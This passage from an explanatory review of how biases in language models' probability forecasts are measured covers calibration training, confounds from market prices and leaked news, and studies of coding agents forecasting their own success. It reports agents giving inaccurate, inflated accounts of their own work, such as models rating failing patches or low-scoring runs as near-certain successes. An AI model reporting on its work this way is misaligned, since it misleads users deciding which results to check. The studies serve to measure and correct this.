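Training worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3, an open model, with a reward of 1 minus the squared error of its forecast. Its average forecast moved close to 50%, its calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.03, and its ranking improved. A Platt correction, fitted on half of the questions in each field and applied to the other half, gave the untrained models much of the same benefit. It lowered Claude's Brier score from 0.277 to 0.200 with almost no change in its AUC, so most of Claude's excess error came from the level and spread of its probabilities. Another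 version of the trained model, which outputs a probability directly instead of writing it as text, still did better after the same correction, with a Brier score of 0.171.

It is less clear whether the training taught the model to judge evidence without bias in general. When the researchers trained that second version on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in ranking. They acknowledge that the shared 50% base rate may explain this. The model may have learned mainly that half the hypotheses in such questions are true. If so, it would still give hypotheses about 50% in a laboratory where only 10% of them are true, and the training would have replaced a No-bias with a large Yes-bias.

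### Market prices in the prompt

A market price in the prompt can hide a model's own bias. Cho and Koshiyama found no Skew in their models when the text stated the probability, and they conclude that the distortion arises when a model has to construct a probability rather than read one. Asking every question both with and without the price shows how much of the forecast is the model's own.

Some studies also use market prices instead of outcomes for unresolved questions. This saves time, but any error in the prices enters the measurement. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) compared Polymarket prices with results and found that contracts priced at about 35 cents paid out nearly six percentage points less often than the price implied, while those at about 60 cents paid out seven points more often. Those prices were too close to 50%, so a well-calibrated model's estimates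 would look too extreme next to them.

Prices can also be optimistic. In the study of Manifold markets about people's own goals, Chen and colleagues estimate that a market priced at 50% resolved Yes only 39% of the time, compared with 47% for markets about outside events. If a researcher treated the personal markets' prices as the correct probabilities, a perfectly calibrated model would appear pessimistic. Forecasts can be biased on particular subjects even when they are well calibrated overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes this pattern in an analysis of about a million questions, which found consistent over- or underestimation in some important areas.

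### Leaked answers and retrieved news

Correct leaked answers shrink a measured bias if Yes and No answers leak equally often, but they probably don't when the model can search the news. The press reports a new chief executive the same day but usually doesn't report that a company has kept its old one. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen and a model gives each a 25% chance, five points too low. If the model finds reports of ten of the events that happened and raises those forecasts to 100%, its average forecast rises to 32.5%, and its five-point bias toward No looks like a 2.5-point bias toward Yes.

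Date filters do not fully prevent this. Karkar and Chopra limited their searches to articles published before each question's creation date, but some later articles still came through, including some that gave away the answer. They removed the ones they found.

Overlap between training and test questions sometimes matters little. In the biology test, 53% of the test results on genetic variants also appeared as evidence in training questions. Removing all overlapping questions changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005. The untrained models also did better on the overlapping questions, so most of the difference came from those questions being easier.

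News can raise forecasts even when it doesn't reveal the answer, because journalists write about things that might happen. One of Karkar and Chopra's questions was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, the model answered No. After reading headlines that described such a rise as likely, it wrongly answered Yes. On a question about applications to a programme called MATS, news moved a model from a correct Yes to a wrong No, because the articles were about a truck show with the same initials. A few examples can't show whether news raises or lowers forecasts on average. A test of directional bias should report the average forecast with and without news, which the study does not do.

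### The forecast horizon

The chance that an event happens before a deadline depends on how much time is left. An event with a 5% chance of happening each month has a 46% chance of happening within a year. A model that gives too little weight to the deadline might answer 40% for both a one-month and a one-year deadline. Its estimate would be 35 points too high for the month and 6 points too low for the year, so its average error would depend on the mix of deadlines in the question set.

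The direction of an error can even change while the same questions are open. Chen and colleagues compared Manifold markets about personal goals with markets about outside events. At the same opening price, the personal markets resolved Yes 3.0 percentage points more often than the others. At the same price a week before closing, they resolved Yes 5.3 points less often. The crowd looks slightly pessimistic about people's goals at opening and clearly optimistic a week before closing.

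Market prices may also overstate the chance of unlikely events that are far off. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) uses a theoretical model to predict that a market would price an event two years away with a 5% chance at about 11%, because betting against an unlikely event ties up a lot of money for a small gain. Although this price is predicted rather than measured, it is a reason to be careful when comparing a language model's estimates with long-term prices.

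Deadlines also affect which questions enter the test. A question such as "Will the company get a new chief executive by 31 December?" can resolve Yes on any day, but it can resolve No only at the end of the year. Suppose a researcher collects 100 such questions in January, each with a 30% chance of Yes spread evenly over the year, and in July keeps only those that have resolved. About 15 will have resolved, all Yes. A model that correctly gave each question a 30% chance will appear to be 70 points too low. The researcher can avoid this by including only questions whose deadline has passed.

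Selecting questions that are still open on a given date has the opposite effect, because questions that resolved Yes early are already gone. This may be why only 26% of the 78 questions in the PaLM 2 test resolved Yes, compared with 40% of the 351 questions they came from. The selection does no harm here, since the forecaster also knows that the event has not happened yet, but the lower base rate helped hide the model's No-bias.

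### Coding each outcome as good or bad

These choices can separate outcome optimism from Yes-bias only if someone also labels the event in each question as good or bad for the people concerned. The label flips when the question is reversed. Whoever assigns it should not see the forecasts or the results, because knowing that a project failed can affect how desirable it seems.

People can judge fairly reliably whether the person asking a question would want a Yes when the question concerns one person's own life. Two research assistants working with Chen and colleagues labelled 726 sampled questions this way without seeing the outcomes, and their labels agreed closely. An automatic rule that looked for words about problems such as illness and missed deadlines found only about 47% of the questions about unwanted outcomes, although between 86% and 90% of the questions it flagged were about such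 outcomes.

Optimism looks smaller when unwanted outcomes aren't labeled as unwanted. Suppose a test has 500 wanted and 500 unwanted outcomes, and a model's probabilities are five points too high for the wanted ones and five points too low for the unwanted ones. A rule that catches 47% of the unwanted outcomes, and is correct in 88% of its flags, would flag 267 questions and leave 265 unwanted outcomes among the other 733. The average error would be −3.8 points for the flagged questions and +1.4 for the rest. Half the difference is 2.6 points, so the test would understate the model's five points of optimism by almost half.

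## Testing agents' forecasts of their own success

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, taking an action such as running a command, reading the result, and choosing the next action. An agent's forecasts of its own success are convenient to test because researchers choose the tasks and learn the outcomes within minutes or hours. The forecasts also matter in practice because people who use agents have to decide which tasks to delegate and which results to check.

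### Before, during and after the task

The researcher asks the agent to estimate its probability of success at up to three points. Before the task, the agent has only the description and perhaps the files it would have to change. During the task, it also has the work so far. After the task, it has the finished work but no test results. The researcher then scores the work independently, usually with tests hidden from the agent, and subtracts the share of tasks that succeeded from the average forecast. This difference is the mean signed error, which studies of agents usually call overconfidence.

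Asking an agent for a forecast during a task can change how it does the task. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the average success rate fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as the agents had to report more about their uncertainty. To avoid this, a researcher can record the whole run first, then show parts of the record to a fresh copy of the model and ask it for the forecast.

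Runs that never finish should normally count as failures, because leaving them out raises the measured success rate and makes the agent's overestimate look smaller.

### Three models on 100 hard coding tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that typically require changes to several files. One copy of each model wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code), and other copies estimated the chance that it would succeed. The forecasting copies could read files but not run code.

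| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the task, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the task, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

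Gemini's reviewers gave its patches a 77% chance of success, but only 22% succeeded. With 100 tasks, the overestimates of 34 to 55 points in the ordinary review have standard errors of five or six points, so they are too large to be due to chance. Claude's underestimate of ten points late in the task is only about two standard errors from zero.

Forecasts made before the task distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made in the ordinary review, although the reviewers had more information. The AUCs were 0.62 before the task and 0.58 in review for GPT, 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude. None of these differences is significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer and draws attention away from how hard the task is.

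GPT's and Claude's forecasts usually fell during the task, but they fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. The average forecast therefore moved closer to the success rate, though the forecasts did not become much better at predicting which tasks would succeed.

The last row comes from reviewers prompted to find bugs before giving a probability. In one case, a patch that added a missing field to a list failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success, while the reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that another function would still leave the field out.

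For all three models, the bug-finding prompt produced a lower ECE than the ordinary review or the forecasts made before the task. For GPT, however, it lowered forecasts about as much on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points). For Gemini and Claude, it lowered forecasts more on bad patches than on good ones, though neither difference is significant. A Platt correction of the ordinary forecasts brought GPT's ECE down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But with an AUC of 0.58, the corrected forecasts must be close to 35% for nearly every patch, so they hardly help anyone choose which patches to check.

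Even the bug-finding forecasts were poor probability estimates. Their Brier scores were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, all worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

### From single functions to long tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on older models. In the first, Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench, and attempted the tasks separately. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve.

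Among the Claude models, the overestimate shrank steadily as general capability rose, and the AUC appeared to improve too. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the whole task before giving its forecast.

In the second experiment, each model received nine contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. An accepted contract paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average. The models' decisions were mostly consistent with their own forecasts, but because those forecasts were too high, the models accepted too many contracts.

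Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Its forecasts fell much less than its acceptance rate, so most of the change came from the model requiring a higher chance of success before accepting. GPT-4.1 barely changed and earned roughly nothing. All the models' average forecasts were still above 50% after eight contracts, even though the prompt included an instruction to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence.

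In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and all ten models overestimated it. The Claude Sonnet models' overestimates grew as they worked, and only GPT-4o's shrank substantially. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

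The Sonnet result is the opposite of the steep fall that Kaddour and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.5. The two studies used different models, tasks and forecasters. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work to forecast its own success, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy to look for signs of confusion in another agent's unfinished work. A claim that agents become more or less optimistic as they work therefore has to specify who made the forecast.

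### Forecasting the remaining cost

An agent can also be optimistic about how much budget a task will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents using five models finish their tasks without a budget limit, then replayed each record turn by turn. At each turn, they asked the same model for a range that would contain the budget still needed, or for the answer "impossible" if the task could no longer succeed.

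The four settings were a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require web-style searches, software problems from SWE-bench, and a simulated firm that manages a warehouse. In the first three, the budget was the number of tokens. For the firm, it was money, time and storage space.

Suppose an agent predicts that it needs another 800 to 1,200 tokens. If it actually needs 1,500, the range was too low, which is an optimistic miss. If it needs 600, the range was too high, which is a conservative miss. The signed miss rate is

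signed miss rate = share of optimistic misses − share of conservative misses

If 50 of 100 ranges are too low, 20 are too high and 30 contain the true cost, the signed miss rate is +30 points. Like the mean signed error, it can be zero even when many forecasts are wrong, so a researcher should also report the share of ranges that contain the true cost. In *BAGEN*, that share was between 0% and about 50%, depending on the model and setting.

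Lin and colleagues report optimistic and conservative misses separately. Optimistic misses were more common in all 20 combinations of model and setting, at every stage of the work, so the signed miss rate was always positive. In one appendix chart caption, however, they limit this claim to most models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B were the most optimistic, and the two Claude models were the closest to balanced.

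An unbiased forecaster can still have a positive signed miss rate. Suppose a task needs 1,000 tokens half the time, 2,000 in 30% of cases and 4,000 in the other 20%. The narrowest range with a 50% chance of being right contains only 1,000, and all its misses are optimistic. A forecaster who knew these chances exactly and gave this range would have a signed miss rate of +50 points. *BAGEN* encouraged such answers by asking for ranges that were as tight as possible without specifying how often they should contain the true token count. Asking for one number that the token count has a 10% chance of falling below, and another that it has a 10% chance of exceeding, would solve the problem, because a calibrated forecaster would then miss equally often on both sides.

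The study's pilot asked for a single number instead of a range. These estimates were also below the true cost more often than above it, for all five models on both tasks. This is better evidence of optimism than the ranges are, although a model that gave the most common cost instead of the median would show the same pattern.

The models were also slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still answered that the task was feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their warnings were still useful, since stopping a run at the first answer of "impossible" saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model. It also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

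### Success is both the Yes answer and the good outcome

When an agent overestimates its chance of success, the cause could be outcome optimism or a Yes-bias, because success is both the outcome the user wants and the event described in the question. To separate the two biases, the researcher also has to ask, in a separate conversation, for the probability that the work fails at least one hidden test. The researcher can then use the algebra for complementary pairs to calculate each bias from the errors in the two estimates.

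GPT-5.2-Codex's reviewers, for example, gave success an average probability of 73%, but 35% of the patches succeeded, an error of +38 points. If they had given failure an average of 27%, the whole error would be optimism. If they had instead given failure an average of 85%, 20 points too high, the error would be 29 points of Yes-bias and nine of optimism.

Neither Kaddour and colleagues nor Barkan and colleagues asked for the probability of failure. Even with the bug-finding prompt, which changes what the reviewer looks for, the reviewer still estimates the chance that the patch is correct. The lack of a question about failure matters most for Gemini, whose forecasts before the task averaged 99%. A model that answered 99% to any question about the task, including whether it would fail, would produce the same average without being optimistic.

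Cho and Koshiyama's scores imply Yes-biases of at most about eight points for their sixteen models, far smaller than most of the errors here. But a model's Yes-bias changes with the kind of question, so those figures can't simply be subtracted from coding agents' errors.

*BAGEN* partly tests whether models seem optimistic only because they tend to give high numbers. When models estimate cost, a low number is the optimistic answer. A habit of giving high numbers would make them overestimate cost, so it can't explain their underestimates. But estimating cost is a different task from estimating the probability of success, so this result doesn't show how much of the error in the other two studies is optimism.

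Asking for both probabilities would still not show that a model is optimistic about *itself*, because it might overestimate any programmer's chances. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini each review patches by both models on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models preferred GPT's patches, which succeeded more often in the full set of tasks. The results are little evidence that the models generally prefer their own work.

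### Hard tasks make hedging look like optimism

Agent benchmarks are often hard, because developers want them to distinguish between the best models. On hard tasks, hedging toward 50% makes estimates too high. The invented figures below compare a hedging agent, which moves every forecast halfway to 50%, with an agent whose forecasts are always 15 points too high.

| Tasks | Success rate | Hedging agent | Error | Optimistic agent | Error |
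|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 35% | +15 | 35% | +15 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 0 | 65% | +15 |
| Easy | 80% | 65% | −15 | 95% | +15 |

The two agents are indistinguishable on the hard tasks. A test therefore needs easy, medium and hard tasks, and it should report the error at each level. Very easy tasks leave little room for overestimates, so it is also useful to report the intercept and slope of a logistic fit.

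The researcher should sort tasks by other models' success rates or by the time people need for them, which are fairer measures of difficulty than whether this agent solved them. If the researcher sorted them by the agent's own results, any forecast above 0% would be too high for a failed task, and any forecast below 100% would be too low for a solved one.

Having an agent repeat a task can also show whether it can tell its good attempts from its bad ones. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen2.5 agent to predict its success and compared attempts at the same task. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but had much more trouble telling which attempts at a given task would succeed. A high AUC across tasks may therefore show only that the agent can tell easy tasks from hard ones.

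Kaddour and colleagues used only hard tasks and did not report errors by difficulty. However, hedging pulls forecasts towards 50%, so it can't raise an average above 50%. In the ordinary review, it therefore can't explain at least 23 points of GPT's error, 27 of Gemini's and 11 of Claude's. Hedging could explain all of Claude's error when it looked for bugs, since its average forecast was 47%, but not its forecast of 17% late in the task, which was below the success rate of 27%.

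The second experiment by Barkan and colleagues is the clearest test of whether the models are optimistic or just hedging toward 50%. Half the contracts were for tasks that all the models could solve and half were for tasks that none could, so the success rate was 50% by design, and hedging alone would have produced an average forecast of 50%. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%. The paper does not break down errors by task difficulty for the other two experiments.

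In *BAGEN*, success rates in the first three settings ranged from 7% to 76%, and optimistic misses outnumbered pessimistic ones in every setting. *BAGEN* also set targets for the simulated firm that exactly half the runs could reach. At the first turn, Claude Opus 4.7 got the score that a model gets by giving the same answer every time. That answer must have been "feasible", because always answering "impossible" would have been wrong for all 64 reachable runs, and Claude made that error only 50 times in the whole test. However, the test recorded answers rather than probabilities, so a model that thought each target only 55% likely to be reachable would also have answered "feasible" every time.

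*Blind Spots* (2026) compares forecasts on two sets of command-line tasks, one harder than the other. The models made them before taking any action.

| | Overestimate on the easier set | Overestimate on the harder set |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

All three lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell, so their overestimates grew. Hedging would produce such an increase, but the increase is small compared with the overestimates themselves. Unless the two sets were close in difficulty, most of the error must be a shift that affects forecasts for both.

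### Results on newer models

*AgentTime* (October 2026) tests agents on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. After doing the work, the agents had to predict their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and often predicted around 80% even when they had done badly.

Their successors erred in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated its score, and on several runs that scored below 50% it gave itself a score in the mid-90s, which hedging can't explain. Claude Opus 5 underestimated its score most of the time, usually by more than ten points. On two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%, it predicted 86%. Hedging would produce underestimates of such high scores, so they don't by themselves show pessimism. The comparison between generations is imperfect because the older models rated themselves in the same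 turn as the work and the newer ones in a separate turn.

The size of the error also depends on the agent's instructions and tools. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents scientific tasks, such as estimating the distances of galaxies from images, and compared the score each agent expected with the score it received. The agents were too optimistic on average, but full task instructions sharply reduced the error, as did a tool that let the agents check their score while working. Telling them to verify their answers had little effect, and about three quarters of the runs checked only the format. Claude Sonnet 5 was better calibrated than the largest Qwen model.

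These averages probably understate how much the agents overestimated their success, because Wiedmann and colleagues scored only runs that finished, and between 5% and 38% of runs on each task did not. Finishing also depended partly on chance, since in 42% of the set-ups the same agent with the same instructions finished on some attempts and ran out of time on others. One attempt per task is enough to estimate the average error over many tasks, but estimating an agent's chance of success on a particular task takes several attempts.
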